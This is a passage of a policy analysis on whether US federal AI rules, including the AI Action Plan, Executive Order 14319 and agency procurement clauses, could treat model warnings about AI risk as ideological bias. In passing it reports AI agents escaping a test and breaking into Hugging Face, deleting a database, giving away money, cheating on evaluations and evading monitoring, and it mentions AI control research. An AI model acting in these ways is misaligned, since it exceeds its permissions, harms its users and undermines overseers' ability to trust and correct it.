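The more important line concerns the centre's evaluations, which are to "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick did not define "demonstrable", and "such as" leaves the list open. Here is how some AI warnings would fare if somebody used his announcement to sort them:

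| Warning | Does the announcement cover it? |
|---|---|
| This model could help someone attack a computer network | Yes, by name |
| This model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon | Yes, by name |
| A Chinese model may contain a hidden backdoor | Yes, under a separate task on adversaries' systems |
| AI agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face | Probably, as cybersecurity, although it happened a year later |
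| More advanced AI could escape human control | Not named, and hard to demonstrate in advance |
| AI companies should slow down | No, because it is a policy rather than a risk |

A risk can presumably be "demonstrable" before it causes harm, since evaluators test a model's knowledge of biology without waiting for an AI-assisted epidemic. They demonstrate the risk by measuring what the model can do. By the same standard, they could demonstrate parts of the loss-of-control risk, for example by testing whether an agent tries to leave a confined environment or hide from monitoring. They could not demonstrate the forecast that a future system will do this successfully and permanently.

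Lutnick asks the centre to look for "covert, malicious behavior", but only in adversaries' systems. The announcement therefore clearly covers a Chinese model that secretly works against its users. It would cover an American model that did the same only if this counted as a further risk beyond the examples listed after "such as".

This concerns what a small office tests and has no legal bearing on what a model may tell its users. Still, a developer or contracting officer might borrow the phrase to separate acceptable warnings from speculation. Answer A, the list of incidents given to the analyst with the payments plan, would pass that test easily. Answer B, with its forecast about losing control of more advanced AI, might fail, but for lack of evidence rather than for its politics.

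Britain had made a similar change a few months earlier. In February 2025 it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias or disinformation, Fortune reports. Dropping "safety" from an institute's name is therefore weak evidence, by itself, that a government has stopped worrying about dangerous models.

### The work that continued

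Many people who followed the institute closely thought little had changed except the name. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its primary role as "more or less the same". MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission and credited bipartisan support for that continuity. MacKenzie was writing for an advocacy group that wanted the institute to survive, but the later record mostly supports this view.

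In October 2025 the centre was still buying tests of what advanced models know about chemical and biological weapons. Signature Science (2025), one of its contractors, announced that it could receive task orders under a $3 million ceiling through what it called an "AI Safety" ordering agreement. The word "safety" was apparently still acceptable in a contract four months after Lutnick's announcement.

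Some important staff also stayed. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting models to do what people intend), was still the centre's head of AI safety in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Two sources told Transformer that the centre was still testing advanced models and doing research as it had under Biden.

The consortium kept its old name until 29 May 2026, when NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium and gave it six task groups. One will support ARIA, the programme that Cruz's committee had described as part of a censorship apparatus. Another, on the limitations of language models, will work with an intelligence research agency on problems including misinformation. NIST also restarted a group on chemical and biological security. The administration probably would not have kept ARIA if it considered this whole field ideological.

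One new restriction covers what members say about the consortium. In its *AI Consortium FAQs*, NIST tells them that they may describe it publicly only in a short approved text and should send drafts of op-eds to NIST for clearance. A member can presumably still warn about AI in its own name, but a cautious organisation might ask NIST first.

The autumn 2026 renaming changed even less. NIST last edited its topic page *Super intelligence* (2017) on 30 September, the day after the White House accord. The centre's page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists the same six tasks as Lutnick's announcement, with "SI" in place of "AI" and almost no other changes. It still has the phrase "demonstrable risks" and a research post about AI agents cheating on evaluations, a kind of misbehaviour that matters a lot to people who worry about losing control of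 AI.

### The centre goes quiet

Then the centre's public work largely stopped. The trouble began in April 2026, when the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that some officials attributed the removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic. If they were right, this is the most political episode in the centre's history, although it concerned Burns's former employer rather than any finding about AI.

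On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would submit new models for testing before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The announcement disappeared from the department's website within a week, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). Sources cited by Hindustan Times said White House officials ordered its removal while they finished an executive order on testing.

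In June, after Trump signed that order, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented it. The centre continued testing models internally. Cairncross and his allies wanted security to play a bigger part in evaluating models, and some of their colleagues saw the halt as a bid for control.

Nobody in that account complains that the centre's findings were alarmist or left-wing. David Sacks, the chief critic of "doomers", worried instead that overzealous testing by any agency might slow companies down. The officials who silenced the centre seem to have done so because they took dangerous models seriously and wanted security agencies to handle them. Silencing the centre is bad for public knowledge, but the apparent motive doesn't fit well with the theory that the government was suppressing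 an ideology.

The halt had an exception. The most recent item on the centre's page is an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. The centre had earlier published tests of Chinese models that included a check for political narratives. Assessing a competitor's model publicly while saying nothing publicly about American ones suits a government in a technology race, but it leaves Americans less informed about the models they are most likely to use.

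### Politicised or promoted?

On 12 October, CNA carried a report from The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official blamed the planned move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

In November, the Associated Press (AP) reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* that, according to two former government officials, the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Burns's replacement had resigned after a few months, leaving NIST's head as acting director. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and Congress had started asking why in August.

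AP reports that critics fear the White House is politicising the centre, and that its findings "could be altered or muted in deference to the tech industry". Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, thinks model safety is becoming a national security matter that the executive handles in secret. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* offers some evidence for this. It reports that in November the administration refused to release key documents about its testing framework, despite having reached an agreement over them in a records lawsuit. Burns's removal also suggests that a director's political connections can matter.

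Others told AP that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. The centre needs both. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's by AP's count. Transformer found that it had only a peripheral role in June, when the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's most advanced models, even though it seems to have tested one of them days before. Test results do little good if they stay in the Commerce Department while others make the decision. Officials there might at least listen to three people with offices at the White House.

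Both could easily be right, since an office can gain influence and lose independence at the same time. As of November, the centre had not resumed publishing critical assessments of American models. If it did so while its staff reported to the White House, the fear of politicisation would look exaggerated.

Under either reading, the renaming is weak evidence that a model would lose its warnings. The institute's history shows part of the first step, labelling, because Republican politicians called federal AI safety work censorship and NIST dropped "safety" while asking for less ideological bias. But the politicians objected mostly to rules on speech, not to the fear of losing control of AI. The history does not show the second step, since nobody with authority read a rule against ideological content as covering AI warnings. There is also no sign that the centre tested American models for such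 warnings or that a developer removed any.

The halt in publication could weaken AI warnings even without a neutrality rule, because a model can only cite public evidence. The analyst reviewing a plan to let agents run a payments system would find a federal test of how agents handle money more useful than news stories about a trading bot. Sayash Kapoor, who studies agent evaluations, told AP that no standard process yet exists for testing how safely agents act in the real world, even when they are only booking a flight.

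## The AI Action Plan and the terms to be cut from federal risk guidance

In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House told NIST to remove misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its main guidance on AI risk. The plan came out on 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick renamed the institute and on the same day as the procurement order.

Climate change differs from the other terms on that list because it is a claim about the physical world, which scientists can test. DEI is a set of social policies, and misinformation is a kind of speech. The claim that people could lose control of advanced AI is also about what will happen in the world, regardless of who finds it politically convenient. If officials can list climate change next to DEI, they could presumably list loss of control of AI too.

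### "Objective truth" and "top-down" bias

Officials Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio signed the plan's introduction, which calls for AI systems to be free from ideological bias and to pursue "objective truth rather than social engineering agendas" when people ask for facts or analysis. The federal analyst who asks a model to review a payments plan is asking for analysis, so by this standard the model should mention the AI agents that deleted a database or gave away money.

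The AI Action Plan later calls for developers to build AI with freedom of expression in mind, and for government policy not to interfere. It recommends that NIST revise its risk guidance, that agencies buy only from developers whose models are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias", and that the renamed institute test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship.

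NIST would be editing its own document, and a government can change its own advice without censoring anybody, though it is a little awkward to promise free speech and then list subjects to delete. The purchasing recommendation could affect models' output more. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called neutrality an "impossible, vague standard" that the administration could use as a weapon, according to Axios' *Trump's AI Action Plan gives AI industry lots to smile about* (2025).

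The phrase "top-down" narrows the standard somewhat, because it suggests a slant that a developer deliberately imposes rather than one that a model picks up from its training text. Kratsios also used the phrase when he briefed reporters, according to Nextgov's *White House unveils AI action plan targeting regulation and ‘ideological bias’* (2025). If Kauk is right, models' estimates of AI risk come at least partly from human writing, so an official could not easily call them top-down. But an instruction never to mention loss of control would be a clear case of top-down bias.

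### What the Risk Management Framework is for

NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress called for it in a 2020 law. More than 240 organisations from industry, academia, civil society and government contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The framework is a general method for anyone who builds, buys or uses AI, and following it is voluntary.

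The method has four functions, which NIST calls govern, map, measure and manage. An agency that wanted AI agents to run its payments system would make somebody responsible for the project (govern), work out what the agents could do and whom they could harm (map), test how often they send the wrong amount (measure), and perhaps require a person to approve large transfers (manage).

Voluntary guidance can still become binding through contracts. A client note from the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), singles out developers whose contracts require them to base their internal rules on the framework. But the framework covers how organisations manage risk, not what their models may say. If NIST deleted every mention of climate change, a company that follows the framework might pay less attention to its emissions, but it would not have to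 stop its model from discussing the climate.

NIST does not appear to have made the cuts yet. In August 2026, its page for the *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) quoted the plan's instruction and described a revised version as "in progress". By early December, more than sixteen months after the plan, there was no sign of that version or of a list of planned cuts.

The instruction may be hard to carry out. The framework's executive summary contains none of the three terms, but it lists "the environment, and the planet" among the things AI can harm and presents "equitable" AI as a goal. NIST's editors therefore have to decide whether to remove only the three terms or also any language that resembles them.

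In the same summary, NIST writes that AI risks can be long-term or short-term, high- or low-probability, and high- or low-impact. A forecast of catastrophe fits this description as a risk with a disputed probability and a huge impact. The White House did not ask NIST to change that description. If the revision removes it, or drops "safe" from the characteristics of trustworthy AI, that would be decent evidence that officials had extended the list of cuts to include concern about AI risk.

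Companies reacted faster than NIST. Nine days after the plan came out, Bloomberg Law's *Defining AI Bias Challenges Companies Under New Trump AI Plan* (2025) reported that the plan was pushing companies to test their systems for anything the administration might consider bias. A nervous company could easily extend those tests to warnings about AI danger without being told to, though there is no evidence that any did.

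### How the administration treats worst-case climate scenarios

In the plan's introduction, the officials promise to reject "radical climate dogma" so that the country can build data centres and the power supply to run them. They give no argument for calling it dogma. The administration's reasoning is clearer in *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, an executive order from two months earlier in which Trump set rules for how federal agencies use science.

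Trump criticises agencies there for using RCP 8.5, a climate scenario with very high greenhouse gas emissions. He calls it a worst case that rests on "highly unlikely assumptions", such as burning more coal by the end of the century than anyone could recover, and adds that scientists have warned against presenting it as a likely outcome. He also criticises a fisheries agency for using a worst-case projection of the right whale population that it believed was "very likely" wrong. A court later overturned the agency's opinion.

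This is mostly reasonable. A worst case can help an engineer decide how high to build a sea wall, but it misleads people if an agency presents it as the forecast.

The order is less careful about why agencies used the scenario. In the next paragraph Trump writes that the Biden administration "further politicized science" by promoting DEI, which implies that the coal assumptions were political too. The White House's accompanying fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump is Restoring Gold Standard Science in America* (2025), says outright that agencies used RCP 8.5 to justify policies that hamper the energy industry and that Biden's administration manipulated science for political ends. A sound technical objection thus became an accusation about motives. In his posts about AI in September 2026, Trump made accusations about motives with little technical objection first.

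Marlo Lewis of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called the order a "sea-change in national policy" and praised it for confronting unreliable research, in CEI's *Restoring Gold Standard Science executive order directly confronts the reproducibility crisis* (2025). The Daily Climate's *Trump moves to rewrite the rules of science* reports that more than 6,000 scientists, academics and physicians signed a letter of protest, and lists worst-case modelling among the kinds of research under threat. Barbati-Dajches (2025) of the Union of Concerned Scientists called the order a smoke screen for a political agenda, in *Trump’s Executive Order Puts Science Under the Thumb of Politics*.

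### Could an official use the same rule against AI forecasts?

Under the order, agencies should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only when the law requires it or the scenarios are otherwise relevant to what the agency is doing. An official might cite this rule to remove the forecast about losing control of AI from the analyst's payments review.

The official would need to show that the scenario is highly unlikely. Anyone can check RCP 8.5 by comparing its assumed coal use with estimates of coal reserves, but forecasts about AI rarely contain a number that can be checked this way. The median estimate of 5% in the 2023 survey of AI researchers is also not obviously "highly unlikely", at least for an outcome that bad. The official could cite only the researchers whose estimates were near zero, but the order also requires agencies to weigh all relevant evidence.

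The exception for pertinent scenarios could also apply, because a forecast that AI agents may escape human control seems pertinent to a plan to put AI agents in charge of payments.

Even if an official overcame both problems, the order mostly requires employees to disclose how likely a scenario is and how unsure they are. Answer B does this well by giving a range of expert opinion. The rule also covers optimistic assumptions, so the analyst could use it against a payments plan that assumes the agents will never make a mistake.

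The rule also probably doesn't cover a model's answers. Trump wrote it for federal employees, and told agencies to hold their contractors to it where practicable. An official could argue that an AI company is a contractor and that its model's analysis is "scientific information", which the order defines very broadly, though nobody appears to have tried this. A political appointee in each agency oversees complaints about violations, so a mistaken reading might go uncorrected. But the order applies to national security matters only if the head of the agency decides that it should, and much of the government's interest in dangerous AI concerns national security.

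### Where the comparison with climate change fails

Nearly all climate scientists agree that people are warming the planet, and they have long temperature records to show it. The argument over RCP 8.5 was about one scenario within a well-established field. Researchers have no comparable agreement about an AI catastrophe, which has not happened and may never. An official would therefore find it easier to dismiss a warning about losing control of AI as speculation than to dismiss a warning about climate change.

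Climate change is on the list of terms to be cut despite the evidence for it, which suggests that better evidence may not protect warnings about AI either.

Party politics and energy policy probably did more to put climate change on the list of terms to be cut. Climate change divides the parties far more than AI does, and the administration wanted to build power stations quickly. Few Republican voters will object if a federal document about AI leaves out climate change, but many of them are worried about AI itself.

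Climate change is also marginal to a guide on AI risk, where it comes up mainly because data centres use so much electricity. NIST can cut it and still have a usable guide, but it would be much harder to write a usable guide without covering the risk of AI systems doing things nobody wants.

### The plan's own proposals on AI risk

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), collected in AGORA, a database of AI policies, also includes a promise to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". One of several proposals for doing so is a research programme under DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It would cover interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), robustness against attack, and AI control, which researchers usually take to mean keeping a system within limits even if it tries to get around them.

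The stated reason is that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". Developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, so its behaviour is hard to predict. People who fear losing control of AI give much the same reason for their concern. If a model told the analyst this about the payments agents, it would be paraphrasing the White House, so an official would have trouble calling the statement partisan.

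The White House also wants the renamed institute to lead tests of the most powerful models for national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It expects foreign adversaries to have models with similar dangers soon. It would also require institutions with federal research funding to use synthetic DNA suppliers that screen their orders and customers, and would enforce this rather than rely on voluntary measures.

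Agencies have acted on some of these proposals. More than 400 people attended a May 2026 workshop on handling AI incidents, and NIST says the plan prompted the resulting report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). The report covers attacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunctions and "unintended actions". That autumn, NIST and two security agencies issued voluntary practices for handling cases where AI agents act without instruction and undermine human oversight, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST described the practices as progress on the plan. In August, it also published a draft method for building AI evaluations, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

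Most of the plan is about building AI faster, as Axios points out, and it is not a safety document. It can recommend programmes but not fund them. It does not mention human extinction, or loss of human control by name. The White House wants research on control largely so that the armed forces can use AI in more situations, and someone can want dependable military software without believing that AI might take over.

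Still, the plan proposes federal research on keeping AI under control, and officials who regarded concern about AI danger as an ideology probably would not have proposed that. They could also easily have added the concern to the list of terms to be cut. Sacks was probably the official most likely to want "AI doom" listed next to "climate change", and he signed a plan that left it out.

The plan is weaker evidence about what came later. It was published fourteen months before Trump's "hoax" posts, and the White House could add a fourth subject to the list in one line. Officials could also support research on a danger while objecting to unprompted warnings about it from software they buy. The plan has no test for distinguishing such warnings from ideological bias, and it left the details to the federal procurement rules.

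## Executive Order 14319 and the budget office's memorandum

The AI Action Plan left the meaning of "bias" to the procurement rules, which start with Executive Order 14319, signed by Trump on 23 July 2025. On 11 December, three weeks after the order's deadline, Russell Vought, who runs the White House's Office of Management and Budget, issued a memorandum telling agencies how to apply it. Neither document mentions the dangers of AI. Whether a model's warning about AI counts as ideological content therefore depends on how somebody interprets general language that Trump and Vought wrote with other subjects in mind.

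### What the order requires

Under the order, agencies may buy only LLMs whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The truth-seeking principle applies when a user asks for facts or analysis. The model must be truthful, must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and must "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete ...".

Under the ideological neutrality principle, Trump requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not manipulate their answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". He also tells developers not to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

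It isn't obvious what makes a judgment "readily accessible". The best clue is Trump's later instruction in the order that the budget office let vendors comply by being open about a model's ideological judgments, for instance by disclosing its system prompt, specifications or test results. So at least under the second sentence, a developer can sell the government a model with ideological judgments built in, as long as the developer doesn't hide them.

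The order, as published in the Federal Register, includes three examples of what Trump wants to prevent. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in its images. Another refused to produce images celebrating the achievements of white people, but produced them for other races. A third model's answer was that a user should not "misgender" anyone, even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The order's definition of DEI is also about race and sex throughout.

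In each example the model got a fact wrong, applied a double standard or had absurd priorities. A model that accurately lists incidents involving AI agents does none of these things. The third example also makes it awkward to use the order against warnings of catastrophe, because in it Trump complains that the model didn't take a catastrophe seriously enough.

### Did the memorandum widen the category?

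*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) restates both principles almost word for word, but leaves out "such as DEI" and doesn't mention DEI anywhere else.

Lawyers often interpret a general term in light of the examples next to it. An official who wanted to call concern about AI risk an "ideological dogma such as DEI" would have to explain what that concern has in common with DEI, and would have less to explain if the phrase were only "ideological dogma".

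But the order never limited the category to DEI. "Such as" introduces an example, and Trump calls DEI "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies, which implies there are others. Vought can't amend a presidential order by omitting three words, and he gives no sign of trying to. The omission probably changes very little in law, but it could matter more in practice because contracting officers work from the memorandum and the clauses their agencies base on it.

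A Senate hearing on 10 September 2025 is better evidence of how broadly the category might be applied. Eric Schmitt, a Republican senator from Missouri, complained about ChatGPT's answers to questions his staff had just asked it, according to the official record, *Senate Hearing 119-284*. Some of the questions were about gender and sexuality, but Schmitt also objected that the model had said yes when asked whether masks are an effective way to prevent the spread of COVID-19, and no when asked whether the virus was made in a lab and whether God is real.

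The questions about masks and the virus are factual but have become politically coded, and Trump has tried to do the same to AI risk. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, offered the new order as the White House's response to the whole list, including the questions about gender. Later in the hearing he told another senator that the administration took the matter seriously "no matter what type of bias" a model had. Neither man mentioned AI risk, but Kratsios's answers suggest that the White House would not limit the order to race and sex.

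Schmitt's test was flawed because his staff demanded one-word answers to several questions. A model that has to say yes or no about the origin of COVID-19 can't acknowledge uncertainty, which the order requires it to do. A one-word answer on whether AI will destroy humanity would be misleading whichever word the model chose.

### The three answers under the order

In reply to the federal analyst with the payments plan, a model could list documented incidents (Answer A), add a forecast about losing control of AI (Answer B) or recommend slowing AI development (Answer C). Here is how each does on the order's tests:

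| Test | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it factual information or analysis? | Yes | Yes, but about an uncertain future | Only partly, since it also depends on values |
| Is it a partisan or ideological judgment? | No | No, if it reports the disagreement fairly | Arguably |
| Did the developer intentionally encode it? | Probably not | Depends on the training | Depends on the training |
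| Did the user prompt it, or can the user readily find it? | Prompted | Not directly prompted, but the developer could disclose it | Not prompted, but the developer could disclose it |

Answer A is very easy to defend. The analyst asked about risks, and it is a fact about those risks that a trading agent gave away its entire balance. In a footnote that nearly covers this case, Vought writes that truth-seeking will probably be more relevant than neutrality for a model that summarises cybersecurity incidents, and the attack on Hugging Face was such an incident.

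The best objection to Answer A is that true facts can still mislead. If the model describes the agent that deleted PocketOS's database but not the agents that worked without trouble, the analyst may conclude that disasters are normal. The objection is fair, but the remedy is to add how often such failures happen, or to say that nobody knows, because deleting the incidents would make the answer less accurate.

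Answer B is a harder case because the analyst didn't ask about more advanced systems. An official could say that the forecast falls outside the request, so the truth-seeking principle doesn't protect it. That reading seems too narrow, because developers often replace their models, and an agency that uses AI agents to handle payments this year will probably be using more capable ones before the contract ends.

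The duty to acknowledge uncertainty also strongly supports Answer B. A balanced version reports how widely AI researchers' estimates vary, which makes it hard to call dogma, since people who hold a dogma don't usually point out how many experts disagree with them.

A version of Answer B that flatly predicted that AI will escape human control would lose this protection, as would an answer that flatly ruled it out. If a developer trained its model to tell federal staff that the danger is a hoax, the model would violate the president's order, even though its answers would match his posts.

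This protection is limited because the order requires a model to be truthful in what it tells the user, but not to volunteer everything relevant. A developer whose model sticks closely to the question, and so never gives Answer B, would comply with both principles. The order is therefore a decent defence against an official who objects to the forecast, but it does little to stop a developer from avoiding the subject.

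Intent also complicates Answer B. A developer doesn't intentionally encode an estimate that its model merely picked up from human writing. But some developers worry about AI themselves, and if one of them wrote training guidelines telling its model to take loss of control seriously, an official could reasonably call this intentional and cite the guidelines as proof. The dispute would then be about whether taking the danger seriously is an ideological judgment or ordinary engineering caution, and neither Trump nor Vought says anything that would settle it.

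Answer C is the one at risk of violating the neutrality principle, because it takes a side in a current policy dispute. A developer would probably violate the principle if it deliberately trained its model to recommend a slowdown unprompted and told nobody.

Even so, the developer need not remove the judgment. It is "prompted" if the analyst asks whether the country should slow down, so the model could give it only in answer to that question. The developer could also disclose that its model leans towards caution, which arguably makes the judgment "readily accessible". Disclosure is a less secure option than it was in July 2025, because Vought asks vendors for documents but doesn't repeat the assurance that disclosing a judgment is enough to comply.

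Much of the advice a model might give the analyst falls outside Answer C. "Require a person to approve large transfers" is a recommendation about the plan under review, and it would be just as sensible if nobody had ever proposed slowing down AI. A nervous developer might remove advice like this along with Answer C, which would be a serious loss to the analyst and would not make the model any more neutral.

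### How an official could argue for removal

An official who wants Answer B removed could start with the open category, since Trump named DEI as only one example and Vought dropped even that. The official could then point to the links between effective altruism and the fear of an AI catastrophe, and to people who share that fear, work for the developers and help decide how models talk about it. The official could add that the analyst didn't ask about the danger and that the president calls it a hoax. On this view, a company has used its product to put its own beliefs in front of federal employees, which the order is meant to prevent.

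The official could add that a balanced account can still be slanted, because raising the subject at all is the slant. If a model reviewing a payments plan suddenly summarised the debate over critical race theory, many people would think it had an agenda, even if the summary was fair.

This is a serious argument, and the reply depends on relevance. The possibility of losing control of AI agents plainly bears on whether they can be trusted with payments, while critical race theory does not. But an official who thinks the forecast is ridiculous won't think it relevant either. The official could also rely on the first sentence of the neutrality principle, which includes neither the word "intentionally" nor the exception for judgments that users can readily find.

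Civil liberties groups regard this vagueness as the main problem. In August 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center and three other organisations objected to draft contract terms that use the same principles. They warned that undefined standards could push developers to modify their models to suit an administration's political objectives, and could make the models less accurate and less safe (EPIC, 2026). Their point also applies to warnings about AI danger, though they were not writing about those in particular.

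Still, the official's reading is strained when applied to Answer B. It treats a report of disagreement as dogma and gives no weight to the duty to acknowledge uncertainty. It would also classify a problem as ideology even though the White House's own AI Action Plan proposed to research it. The argument is very weak for Answer A and quite good for Answer C.

The order makes agency heads responsible for compliance, but in practice contracting officers and their lawyers would usually make the decision. It sets up no independent panel and gives nobody the job of defining ideology. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so the analyst couldn't sue to get a missing warning back. A company that lost its contract could still dispute the termination under the contract, and might also have constitutional arguments.

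Most of the time, though, the developer will decide first, by guessing what an official might dislike.

### What vendors have to disclose

Vought's memorandum is mainly about paperwork. At a minimum, agencies must ask each vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy, which explains what customers may and may not do with the model
- a model, system or data card, which typically summarises the training, the known risks and the test scores
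- tutorials or other resources for users
- a way for users to send feedback about outputs that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance can ask for "enhanced" disclosure. This can include the system prompt, the kinds of output that filters block, changes made to comply with any other government's rules, and the results of bias evaluations, such as tests that compare a model's answers to pairs of prompts on political topics. Bias evaluations appear only in this optional tier, so the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* slightly overstates the memorandum when it describes it as an instruction to measure political bias.

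If an agency used the optional tier to ask what a developer's filters restrict, it should learn of any filter set to block warnings about AI. But the agency would not have to publish the answer, and might not object to the filter.

The law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) calls the guidance "relatively limited", since it requires information and doesn't forbid any particular model. The firm also considers it the federal government's most significant regulation of AI up to that point, because the government is the world's largest purchaser of goods and services. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a disclosure rule can have a large effect on a company that is worried about how the customer will use the disclosures.

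The penalties come from a short passage on "materiality". Vought tells agencies to label the relevant requirements as material to eligibility and payment, so that agencies can terminate a contract for default if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Crowell & Moring warn that failing a material requirement could also lead to suspension from federal contracting or expose a company to liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises contractors who knowingly overcharge or deceive the government.

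A single bad answer therefore isn't enough to end a contract. A developer that received a complaint about Answer B would have time to defend the answer, add a disclosure or change the system prompt for that one agency, each cheaper than retraining the model.

### Would a change reach the public?

Vought lists customisable system instructions among the controls that agencies can ask vendors about. An agency that disliked AI warnings could presumably use one to turn them off for its own staff. The process that leads from labelling the warnings ideological to removing them would then stop at step four.

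Kratsios hoped for broader effects. He told Schmitt that selling the government a model that wasn't truth-seeking would have "pretty harsh" repercussions, and that the government had "a lot of leverage" because most developers were keen to sell to it. He described procurement as a way to move companies towards accurate models, and talked about the models the American people would get as well as those agencies would buy.

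The order's wording gives him some support, because it covers how a model is "developed" as well as how an agency sets it up. If an official objected to something a developer had done in post-training, a new system prompt might not be enough. A company that does little federal business could easily find it cheaper to change the model everybody uses than to maintain a separate federal one.

### Exemptions, deadlines and gaps

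The memorandum doesn't apply to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence or military operations, although Vought encourages agencies to follow it for those systems where practicable. He also exempts models that agencies obtain under a free, open-source licence, and AI that a contractor uses incidentally for its own administration.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies, which must include a process for staff to report outputs that violate the principles. They should also amend existing contracts where practicable, and before extending them at the latest. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise. The order has no expiry date, so its two principles could outlast the instructions for applying them.

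Merve Hickok, whose Center for AI and Digital Policy campaigned for federal rules on buying AI, thinks the memorandum is a good start but has large gaps. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026), she objects that vendors may evaluate their own models and that user feedback generally goes to the vendor, which has an obvious conflict of interest. She calls the phrase "to the extent practicable" a massive loophole because most major developers already had federal contracts when Vought wrote the memorandum.

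Hickok is concerned that gaps in the rules will let biased models through. The same gaps make officials less likely to examine a model's warnings about AI, which helps protect those warnings, but they also leave more of the decisions to developers.

### How agencies have applied the memorandum

The Interior Department acted before the deadline. In *Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, McInerny and Brandon (2026) tell the department's buyers to make vendors comply with the principles as set out in Vought's appendix, without adding a definition of ideology. They seem much more interested in speed. They want staff to take sensible risks when buying AI and suggest rewarding them for it, possibly with bonuses. Wherever feasible, they also want buyers to test products before choosing one, but they don't tell them to look for any particular opinion.

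The Energy Department went into far more detail in a letter of 8 May 2026, eight weeks after the deadline. The letter, Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), comes with a contract clause that is noticeably broader than the order:

| | Order | Memorandum | Energy Department clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a model may not favour | "ideological dogmas such as DEI" | "ideological dogmas" | "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" |
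| Does the developer's intent matter? | Yes, for judgments in the outputs | Yes, for judgments in the outputs | Only for "partisan framing" |
| What excuses a judgment? | The user prompted it or can readily find it | The user prompted it or can readily find it | The user explicitly asked for a particular perspective |

The word "viewpoint" matters most for warnings about AI, because a forecast about AI is much easier to describe as a viewpoint than as a dogma. Answer C would probably violate this clause, because disclosing the model's leanings would no longer excuse them. The department repeats the "readily accessible" exception in the letter's definitions but left it out of the clause that contractors have to sign.

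Answer B would probably comply with the clause, because a balanced account of what experts think doesn't seem to promote anyone's viewpoint. The department would also need to find "systematic" bias, which means a pattern across many answers. The clause prohibits systematically disfavouring a viewpoint as well as favouring one, so a model that gave optimistic forecasts about AI and suppressed the pessimistic ones would violate it too.

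Other parts of the clause require warnings, but only about the contractor's own product. The contractor must document the system's known failure modes and give users "warnings describing such limitations and appropriate human review". It must not design the system in a way that hides the limits of its reliability. A company selling payments agents to the Energy Department would have to tell staff if the agents sometimes sent the wrong amount, but it wouldn't have to mention Lobstar Wilde.

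The contractor must also give written notice before it makes material changes to safety policies or content moderation that are likely to affect a model's factuality, neutrality or safety. A decision to filter out warnings about AI would arguably require notice. This requirement is a better safeguard than anything in Vought's memorandum because the contractor must disclose the change without being asked.

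If the department finds a violation, it can give the contractor time to fix it. After that, it can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance history or end the contract. Subcontractors must also accept the clause. For now, the department has excluded its management and operating contracts, the type under which contractors run the national laboratories, because it found the policy too complicated to apply to research. The clause therefore probably doesn't cover a good deal of the department's most advanced AI work.

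Under the Department of Energy's letter, only the department's contracting officers may definitively interpret what the letter means for a contract. Its vocabulary is an odd mixture that won't give them much guidance. The department calls responsible AI "a paramount concern" in federal procurement, fourteen months after NIST deleted "responsible AI" from its research agreement. Two contracting officers in different agencies could easily treat the same answer differently.

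### The Pentagon's version

Many Pentagon systems fall under the national security exemption, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a similar rule. His January 2026 AI strategy bans models with DEI-related "ideological 'tuning'", according to Defense One (2026).

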